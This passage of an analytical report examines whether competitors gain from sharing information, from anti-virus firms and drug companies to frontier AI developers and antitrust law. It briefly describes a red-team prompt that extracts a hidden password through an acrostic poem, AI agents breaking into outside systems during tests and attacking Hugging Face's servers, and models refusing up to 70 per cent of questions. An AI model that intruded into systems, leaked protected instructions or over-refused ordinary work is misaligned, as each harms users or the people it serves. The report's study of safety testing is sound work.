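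Anti-virus companies probably had less to lose from sharing than take-down companies did. A company that receives a virus sample still has to work out how its own product will detect the virus, so the companies can keep competing on quality, price and support. Some take-down companies, by contrast, sold their lists of phishing sites to clients, so sharing the lists would have meant giving away their product.

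Anti-virus companies also limited free-riding by exchanging samples only with established members that had shown they had something to contribute. This put newcomers at a disadvantage, and some complained publicly. Moore and Clayton recommended the anti-virus industry as a model but did not measure how much sharing had improved virus detection. There is also no evidence that exchanging samples led these companies to cooperate on anything besides viruses.

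### Ten drug companies and one model

Drug companies test millions of molecules to see which might become medicines, and they keep the results secret because patents do not yet protect most of the molecules. In the MELLODDY project (2019–2022), ten of these companies trained prediction models on their combined results without showing one another the data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies did it.

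The project used federated learning, and each company's model had two parts. The shared part, called the trunk, learned to pick out features of a molecule that are useful for many predictions. The private part, called the head, turned these features into predictions for the company's own laboratory tests.

Training went through the same steps over and over:

1. Each company ran the model on a small batch of its own data and calculated how to change the model to reduce its errors.
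2. It applied the changes for the head itself and sent only the changes for the trunk, in encrypted form, to a central server.
3. The server added up the ten sets of changes and returned the total.
4. Each company decrypted the total and updated its copy of the trunk.

Each company's test results and heads never left its own computing account. Before loading any data onto the platform, the companies removed the original chemical structures, the names of their tests and the proteins the tests were for. They loaded only a coded description of each molecule, its test results and a few technical settings. No company could see which tests another was running.

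The encryption was essential because changes to a model can reveal a lot about the data behind them. An attacker who saw one company's changes could tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether it had used a particular molecule. The companies therefore added random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose one company's change is 3, another's is 5, and they agree on the random number 20. The first adds it and sends 23, and the second subtracts it and sends −15. The server can add these to get the total, 8, but can't work out what either company contributed. A further secret number, known to all the companies but not to the server, hid the total from the server too.

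A company could still discover from the total that someone had used a certain molecule, but not who. If one company left halfway through, the others could compare the totals before and after and learn about its data. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that allow companies to join or leave only in groups. They also assume that every company follows the procedure while trying to learn what it can, and argue that a company that corrupted the training would damage its own model too.

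### How much the predictions improved

*MELLODDY* (2022), which reports the project's scientific results, puts the combined data at more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. Every company got better predictions than it could make alone, but the improvements were small.

Oldenhof and colleagues report the gains as a percentage of the distance between a company's own model and a perfect one. The typical gain was 4 per cent for predicting whether a molecule would be active in a test, and 2 per cent for predicting how active it would be. The 2026 review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' starting scores for both tasks, from which the absolute gains can be calculated. Each score has a maximum of 1.

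| Prediction | Companies' own models | Distance closed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a molecule is active | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% | From 0.70 to 0.712 |
| How active it is | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2% | From 0.35 to 0.363 |

The range of molecules for which a model could make confident predictions grew by about 10 per cent. Gains were much larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. More data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less, as Tsoy and Konstantinov assume in their model.

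Of the industry cases, this one has the strongest causal evidence. The researchers compared models that each company trained alone with models it trained jointly, and tested them on results not used to train either. Differences between successful and unsuccessful companies cannot explain the improvement, because the researchers compared each company with itself. But they measured predictions, not profits. As of April 2026, no drug designed by AI had reached the market.

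The benefit of taking part also depended on how much data a company contributed. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, a former scientist at AstraZeneca, one of the ten companies, said that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed a little gained more. The models of data pooling predict this. The usual remedy would be to pay the larger contributors, as Moore proposed for phishing. But the encryption that made the companies willing to take part also hid how useful each one's data had been, and Oldenhof and colleagues say that ways to measure contributions privately are largely unexplored.

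### What came after MELLODDY

The companies in MELLODDY had to cooperate extensively before any of them could learn from the others. They agreed on a manual for preparing their data, hired an outside auditor and required at least three companies to review every later change to the code. The European Union helped pay for the project. A company considering such a scheme on its own would have to weigh this work against an improvement of 2 to 4 per cent.

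More sharing followed MELLODDY. Five drug companies, including Amgen, which also took part in MELLODDY, are now testing federated learning on antibodies and similar medicines in a project called FAITE. Eli Lilly, which was not in MELLODDY, lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab if they let Lilly train the models on their data. By April 2026, Lilly had accepted only about 50 of the more than 600 companies that applied. It interviews applicants to check the quality of their science, which helps to keep out companies with little to contribute.

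Some companies have gone further and begun to produce data for everyone. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and a research consortium. The project will publish data on how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that this approach might be better than more complicated federated learning, because the companies' existing data cover too narrow a range of molecules.

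These projects are some evidence that one exchange can lead to others. All of them aim at better data for drug discovery, so they don't show that an exchange makes rivals cooperate on other matters. Lilly's example suggests that the method spread along with any trust among the original ten companies. Demand for training data was growing across the industry and might have produced similar projects without MELLODDY.

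### Chipmakers and airlines

Fourteen American chipmakers founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. The US government paid about half of its $200 million annual budget. *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared changes in research spending at member companies with changes at American chipmakers that had not joined, and estimated that membership reduced members' combined research spending by about $300 million a year.

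Irwin and Klenow interpret the lower spending as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's research. If so, sharing saved them money, which supports the first claim. But spending would also have fallen if some members had cut their own research and relied on what others contributed. Spending data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the companies that joined were mostly larger than those that didn't.

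SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to reveal their own. The consortium soon concentrated on helping the equipment suppliers they shared. Three members left in the early 1990s. The others kept cooperating, though only on research, and later worked on a common roadmap of the technology that chipmakers would need.

Airlines had a stronger reason to share, because a crash at one airline may make passengers afraid to fly with any of them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for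 reporting safety incidents. NASA ran it so that pilots would not have to report to the agency that could punish them.

Since 2007, US airlines have also pooled their safety reports and flight recordings through a programme called ASIAS. A neutral organisation, MITRE, holds the data and removes details that identify an airline or pilot. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but not with a named competitor, which makes *k* small. MITRE's role is similar to that of the go-between in Goltsman and Pavlov's model, who publishes only combined reports.

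The Federal Aviation Administration reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits a joint safety team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators, along with new aircraft and new regulations. Most of the fall came before ASIAS, the industry's data-sharing programme, had collected much data, and accident rates fell in many other countries too. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the improvement came from sharing information.

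The airline case comes closest to supporting the second claim. Members of the safety team used accident and incident data to agree on dozens of measures, such as better training and warning equipment, and airlines adopted many of them voluntarily. But in 1997 a government commission had called for an 80 per cent cut in fatal accidents, and the regulator helped to lead the team. The airlines might have adopted the same measures under that pressure even if they had shared less. They also kept competing just as hard on fares and routes.

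### Failures that leave no trace

All of these cases except phishing concern companies that managed to share for years, so they may make sharing look more rewarding than it is. Suppose twenty groups of companies try it. In ten groups, each member gains 2 and the group continues. In the other ten, each member loses 2 and the group stops within a year. The average effect is zero, but a researcher who arrives five years later will find only the ten groups that benefited.

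Researchers study failed consortia less often than successful ones, partly because failed ones leave little to study. In 1989 seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, planned a joint company called US Memories, which would make memory chips from a design licensed by IBM. They gave up in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest. US Memories never produced results to compare with those of its rivals, and it has attracted far less research than SEMATECH. Von Hippel mentions in a single sentence that companies that processed powdered metals and producers of a laboratory enzyme called klenow rarely or never traded information. Their reasons would be as useful to know as those of the steel companies that did trade.

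Selection also affects evidence for the second claim. Companies that already trust one another are more likely to start sharing information and more likely to agree on other things. Sharing and agreement would therefore occur together even if sharing had no effect on trust. To tell whether it has an effect, a researcher would need a case in which some companies shared for reasons unrelated to their relationship, such as a legal requirement that applied to only part of an industry. The researcher would then have to track what those companies did on other matters.

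## Reports from AI companies that share with competitors

Frontier developers now share some information with one another, and several have published accounts of how it went. These accounts are more relevant than studies of steelmakers or drug companies because they concern the companies the argument is about, but they are less reliable because those companies decided what to share and what to tell the public about it. Most of the accounts are evidence about the first claim, that sharing benefits the party that shares. A plan by three of the companies to set up a standards body is evidence about the second claim, that sharing leads to cooperation on other matters.

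### What six companies agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. One of its tasks was to give AI companies a secure way to exchange information about risks. The Forum began by sharing material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Meanwhile, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year working out what else they could exchange and what legal protection they would need.

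All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information, which only members may exchange.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Who might try to break into a model or manipulate it, and how |
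| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously |

The agreement therefore covers threat information and some capability information, but not know-how for making models more capable, which competitors have the most reason to keep to themselves.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information in confidence, under legal and technical arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Their agreement also limits how recipients may use it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, if one company shares a jailbreak, another can generate similar prompts and train its model to resist them, but it may not use the jailbreak to make its product more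 capable.

In the first section's model, these limits reduce *k*, the loss a company suffers because its rival knows more. They probably reduce it less when the shared information is about capabilities of concern. A company that learns that a competitor's model can carry out cyberattacks unaided may speed up its own research, as rivals do in Ding's model, and nobody could prove that the warning was the reason. The Forum's brief does not explain how members would detect a forbidden use or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

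The Forum warns in its brief that sharing quickly loses value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators. It also advises governments not to let participation trigger a duty to report incidents, because companies would then share less.

### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described the first year of the agreement in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws, and improved safety procedures. The Forum said this helped them make their models safer. It also used the exchange to draft guidance on how models should respond to biology or cybersecurity questions that might come from either a scientist or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing the responses.

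Joint guidance gives the second claim a little support because it goes further than exchanging information. It goes only slightly further, since it deals with the same dangers and does not call for any company to give up a profitable product.

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete" improvements at member companies but did not describe any. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives the following month. The House committee published his statement in the same file as Joyce (2026), *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, by a Google vice president. Meserole confirmed that all six members were still parties to the agreement and called its information-sharing mechanism the first of its kind, but gave no examples of its results. Joyce described a success in which Google found criminals using an AI model to prepare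 an attack on a previously unknown software flaw and worked with the software's maker to fix it. She did not mention any exchange with a competing AI developer.

None of these accounts contains a count or a measured outcome. The Forum has not disclosed which members contributed, how many jailbreaks they exchanged, how many of those worked on a recipient's model, or how quickly the recipient fixed the problem. If the six members shared 120 items in a year, each might have sent 20, or one might have sent 115 and the others one each. The Forum could truthfully report in either case that its members had shared information, but in the second case five of the six would be free-riding.

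A count alone would not be enough. Meserole told the subcommittee that such exchanges should favour useful signals over volume, and one jailbreak that works on every leading model matters more than a hundred that work on none. A better measure, similar to the one Moore and Clayton used for phishing sites, would compare how long a flaw remained in models whose developers had received a warning with how long it remained in other models. The Forum could publish the averages without naming companies, as US airlines do with their pooled safety data.

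The Forum also has an interest in describing its exchange as a success, because its members fund the Forum and a failure would strengthen the case for compulsory reporting. In his testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to build on existing channels, including the Forum's, instead of creating new ones. His account may still be right, but he would probably have given it whether the exchange had achieved a lot or a little.

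One incident raises doubts about how much the agreement changed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all signed it more than a year before their models broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests, yet they disclosed the breaches separately. They may have shared information in private, but if they did, the public gained little from it.

### Companies outside the agreement

The Forum announced in February 2026 that it would try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and in testimony in June, Meserole mentioned only the six members as parties.

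Whether members would benefit from admitting outsiders depends on which of the model's quantities matters most. A smaller developer probably has less to teach them, so *b*, the value of the information they would receive, is low. But *h*, what a company gains from a rival's greater safety, could be high, because members would share the public blame if an outsider's weakly protected model helped someone commit a serious attack. The anti-virus industry limited free-riding by admitting only companies that had something to contribute. The same rule among AI developers would exclude those whose safeguards most need improving.

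The agreement's limits on use could make it easier to admit new members. A new member could still receive more information than it shares, but the limits should prevent it from using that information to compete with the others.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They published the results at the same time that August, so neither had to go first.

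Each company tested models that were already on sale. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests. As far as the published account shows, neither gave the other an unreleased model or explained how it trained its models, so each risked little beyond some embarrassment.

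In one of OpenAI's tests, a model's hidden instructions contained a password, and testers tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters spelled the password. Opus 4 noticed the conflict and wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom" instead. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on this set of prompts. On another prompt, Opus 4 recognised that the user wanted the password but revealed it while explaining that it would not cooperate.

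OpenAI also tested how often the models made false statements when they could not look anything up. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, and many of their answers were wrong. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Anthropic found that o3 behaved most reliably. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

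Either company could have bought access to the other's models and tested them without permission, although the safeguards would have interfered with the tests. But neither could find out by itself how its own models would do on the other's internal tests. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that a company's own tests miss, because a company tends to write tests for the failures it already knows about. In one OpenAI test, for example, testers took prompts that had made particular models disobey their instructions and tried them on the other models. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the prompts targeted its own models.

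OpenAI reported learning only a modest amount. Most of Anthropic's findings matched what OpenAI had found internally or was already working on. Anthropic's tests were new mainly in covering areas to which OpenAI had given less attention, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI also concluded that future tests would be easier if companies standardised the software for running them. Anthropic learned, among other things, that its models refused too often to be useful on OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI recommended that it examine the problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic said it wanted to help the field mature and establish best practices. That would benefit every developer, including those that took no part.

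Neither company's models show clearly whether the exchange made them safer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before the results were published, and reported that the model was better at resisting misuse. OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to its own new training technique and did not identify any change it had made because of Anthropic's findings.

The exercise fits the first claim, since two close competitors volunteered for an exchange in which each gave up little and learned something. It would have been stronger evidence if they had tested each other's models before release. Warnings would then have come in time to prevent harm, but each company would also have learned how far ahead the other was.

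### Rivals with a common adversary

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but their terms of service forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

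OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. That estimate comes from one anonymous person who knew of the officials' findings.

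A common adversary makes sharing more valuable because it raises *h*. If a Chinese company copies Google's model and sells the copy cheaply, OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers too. Anthropic would therefore gain from helping Google prevent the copying, even if Google gave nothing back.

The copier might, however, turn to Anthropic's model instead. Suppose Anthropic would lose 10 if any American model were copied, and a warning from Anthropic would lower the chance that someone copies Google's model by 20 percentage points. If nothing else changed, *h* would be 2. But if half of the prevented copying shifted to Anthropic's model, Anthropic would lose 10 per cent of 10, and *h* would fall to 1. If Anthropic would lose 20 from a copy of its own model, because customers could most easily switch to that copy, *h* would be zero. These numbers are only illustrative, but a company may prefer an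 exchange to a free warning for this reason, even when it and its competitors have a common adversary. An exchange leaves the copier fewer easy targets, because all three companies then know the signs of distillation.

Distillation also raises safety concerns. Meserole told Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. The companies therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to share information about distillation, and the fact that they share it doesn't show which matters more to them. No one has published figures on how many distillation attempts this sharing has detected or stopped. Meserole asked for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular, so legal uncertainty may be limiting what the companies share.

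The exchange may have been easier to start because the companies already had a channel for sharing information about threats. That is some evidence that one exchange makes the next one easier. The exchange is poor evidence for wider cooperation, since companies can act together against a common competitor without competing less with one another.

They have also taken common positions that don't require sharing secrets. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes how both companies warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that keep their models closed stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, and this common interest could explain the agreement even if the two had never shared anything.

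### A standards body of their own

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body that would cover their conduct as well as their information, which makes it the best available test of the second claim among AI developers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

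Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It was still unclear how the body would enforce these standards. A more detailed Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the companies also wanted it to define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary safety promises. They had not decided who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. They were discussing possible leaders, some of whom they had not yet approached.

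The companies that have shared the most, as far as the public record shows, are the ones planning the body.

| Company | Signed the Forum's agreement | Took part in the 2025 joint tests | Named in the distillation exchange | Named as planning the standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
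| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | No |

One would expect this pattern if the second claim were true, but also if sharing had no effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable models, so they are the most attractive targets for distillation and face the most pressure when people worry about advanced AI.

That pressure was intense in 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test the most powerful systems before release. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order. According to Stan, the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before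 the government did anything more. Such an instruction could by itself explain why the three companies began to work on a common plan.

Meanwhile, public alarm was growing. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's servers in July. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and a former Google DeepMind researcher issued a similar warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, and three days later OpenAI confirmed the talks about a standards body, AFP reported. The Forum's agreement had been in force for almost 18 months by then.

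Two comparisons also favour outside pressure as the explanation. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, although Musk's company, SpaceXAI, is not a member of the Forum. Meta signed the Forum's agreement, but its chief executive opposed the joint regulator. Sharing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. But Meta may have shared much less than the others, and Musk gave up nothing by offering his support, so neither comparison rules out a smaller effect from sharing.

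Outside pressure may also explain the sharing. Shortly before the Forum launched in July 2023, all six of its present members promised the White House that they would share information about AI risks. If governments pushed companies first to share and later to agree on standards, companies would do both even if the sharing did not lead to the agreement.

Even if earlier sharing was not the reason the companies decided to cooperate, it could have made their plan easier to carry out. Their safety researchers had dealt with one another for years, and OpenAI had concluded from its joint tests with Anthropic that the two companies needed common testing methods.

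The clearest recent example of one company's restraint encouraging another's involved a public announcement rather than private sharing. Amodei said Anthropic would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. A public promise that outsiders could check seems to have been enough for a competitor to match it, at least in words. Anthropic's promise resembles the small, visible steps that Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019.

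A standards body could also serve its founders' commercial interests. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Others feared that the standards would keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve anything, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to worries about risk. Such cooperation would satisfy the second claim as worded but might do little for safety.

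### What Anthropic kept from other developers

Two months after Amodei called for common standards, Anthropic redacted evidence of how much AI was speeding up its own research, on the grounds that the evidence could accelerate other developers. Anthropic had given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data to study this speedup. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

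The model in the first section accounts for this. Details of how a company speeds up its research are know-how about capabilities, so *k* is large. If faster competitors also make an accident more likely, *h* is negative. With *b* = 10, *k* = 4 and *h* = −2, even a repeated exchange would need a weight of 0.6 on the next round, compared with 0.4 when *h* is zero. Publishing the evidence, unlike an exchange, would have given it to competitors without obliging them to return anything, so it would have benefited Anthropic only if *h* were at least as large as *k*.

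For this kind of know-how, the redactions therefore count against the first claim, but they do not show that Anthropic would refuse a fair trade. Its motive is also unclear, because a company that cared only about profit would have hidden the evidence to protect its lead, but one that cared only about safety might have done the same to avoid speeding up a dangerous race.

Competitors still learned that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed on some tasks, and the models of technology races suggest that such news can make rivals hurry. Anthropic withheld the explanation but allowed METR to publish the conclusion. An evaluator in METR's position acts much like the go-between in Goltsman and Pavlov's model. If developers ever agree to limit their pace, each will need to know whether the others are complying, and an evaluator could tell them without revealing anyone's methods.

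METR's work also shows the risk of relying on what companies publish about themselves. In a separate review, METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic issued in August understated how much the company's research was accelerating. METR could reach this conclusion because it had seen internal data. No outsider has had comparable access to the Forum's records of what its members send one another.

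## Legal and policy analysis of what competitors and rival states can share

Companies that would both gain from exchanging information may still decline because a court could find the exchange illegal, and governments may decline because a rival could use what it learned against them. Lawyers and policy researchers have tried to work out which exchanges are lawful and prudent. Their work cannot show whether sharing will happen or whether it benefits those who share, but it is relevant to both questions because legal risk makes sharing less attractive, and because US law treats agreements to exercise restraint far more strictly than exchanges of safety findings.

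### Why competition law limits what rivals tell each other

People who meet to discuss safety tests can also discuss prices and release dates. If one developer learned that its main competitor would release nothing until September, it could keep its own prices high all summer. It might also spend the extra time on safety testing, so sharing a release date can improve safety while weakening competition.

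Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", whatever the motive. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private parties can all sue.

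Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to AI developers.

| What the developers do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, exchange incident reports or jointly build models for safety research | Low |
| Give each other access to unreleased models | Higher if a competitor can infer commercial plans |
| Exchange release dates, prices or product plans | High, even without a formal agreement |
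| Agree to pause development together | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| Set a minimum price to pay for safety research, or divide up customers | Probably illegal whatever the motive |

Felstead expects courts to uphold most safety cooperation if anyone challenges it, but argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies. In the first section's model, with *h* = 5 and *k* = 4, a company that shares alone comes out ahead by 1. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody sues and proves a loss of 50. Private parties who win such cases can collect three times their loss, so the expected cost is 1 per cent of 150, or 1.5, and the company does better by keeping quiet.

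The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already reduces this cost. Competitors that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages. In the example, this cuts the expected cost to 0.5 and makes sharing worthwhile again. Courts must also judge such a venture under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. It does not cover exchanges of price or sales information that the research does not require, and part of its protection applies only if the companies have a contract.

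### From sharing findings to slowing down

The legal risk rises sharply when companies use what they learn to hold back together. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that whenever one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should also pause work on similar models. Felstead compares four ways to arrange this:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. Without an agreement, there is little legal risk.
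- The companies sign a contract to pause. A court could treat this as a restriction on output.
- Each company signs its own contract with the same outside auditor, which tells all of them when to pause. This is also risky, but an independent auditor with fixed tests would give the companies a better defence.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break competition law.

The 1993 act would not protect a joint pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, under a transparent process that outsiders can review.

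Companies that value an exchange of information could threaten to end it if a partner breaches a shared safety standard. If the standard limits what they may release, writing that threat into an agreement might turn a lawful exchange into an unlawful restraint of trade. Competition law therefore obstructs one of the main ways sharing could lead to wider cooperation.

### The dispute over an exemption

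In September 2026 Amodei asked for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development. A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane cited airlines as an example of competitors that help each other with safety.

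The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about safety work in general, most of which Felstead considers low-risk, while Amodei wanted permission to slow down together, which Felstead considers risky.

The request met strong opposition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that regulations would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, while an exemption would let the established ones cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI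 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Competition lawyers have mostly looked for something short of an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

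Another expert on the panel doubted that safety could justify such an agreement. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh effects on competition, and greater safety is not obviously one of them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Developers that test each other's models can argue that testing improves their products, which benefits competition, but that would be harder to argue for an agreement to delay products.

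Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe their plan, and the department says it does not intend to sue, says it will sue, or declines to take a position. A favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop private parties from suing. As of November 2025, according to Felstead, frontier developers had not asked for a review, perhaps because an unclear answer would leave them worse off.

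Until December 2024, the two agencies also had guidelines with "safety zones" for collaborations they presumed lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither would have helped much if all the leading AI developers had wanted to work together, since they would have had a large market share and few comparable competitors outside the group.

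Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue instead, in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, for a bill that would keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

There is little evidence of how much useful sharing the law has prevented. Anthropic asked the government for guidance in 2024, and lawyers spent about a year helping to prepare the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. But the agreement and the joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without an exemption. A company that doesn't want to share its findings also has a reason to blame the law.

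### Protection for sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. It therefore covers AI developers when they warn one another about, for example, hackers trying to steal a model. The act does not protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

However, the exemption covers threats to information systems and the data on them. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, the main danger is to people, so the exemption may not apply. Congress also wrote the act to expire in September 2025. It lapsed that October, and in November Congress renewed it only until the end of January 2026. A developer that wants to rely on the exemption after that has to check that a later renewal is in force.

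Felstead favours a similar exemption for AI. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would protect any exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies warn one another about systems escaping human control, biological and cyber threats, and Chinese companies' efforts to extract data. Claims Journal's list of what the exemption covers does not mention chemical weapons, so the jailbreak in the example might still fall outside it. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By mid-September, Congress looked unlikely to pass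 any AI proposal before the end of the year.

An exemption would remove the risk of a lawsuit for sharing threat information but would not give companies a new reason to share it. In the example with a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit, it would restore the original gain of 1. If *k* were larger than *h*, a company that shared alone would still lose, even if it could not be sued.

### Which research rival states could share

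Competition law does not stop governments from cooperating, but a rival state can do more harm with what it learns than a rival company can. A rival state also benefits from the other side's safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China could end with humanity losing control of AI, which would be a disaster for both countries. The first section's *h* could therefore be very large.

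Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of research by asking whether cooperation could:

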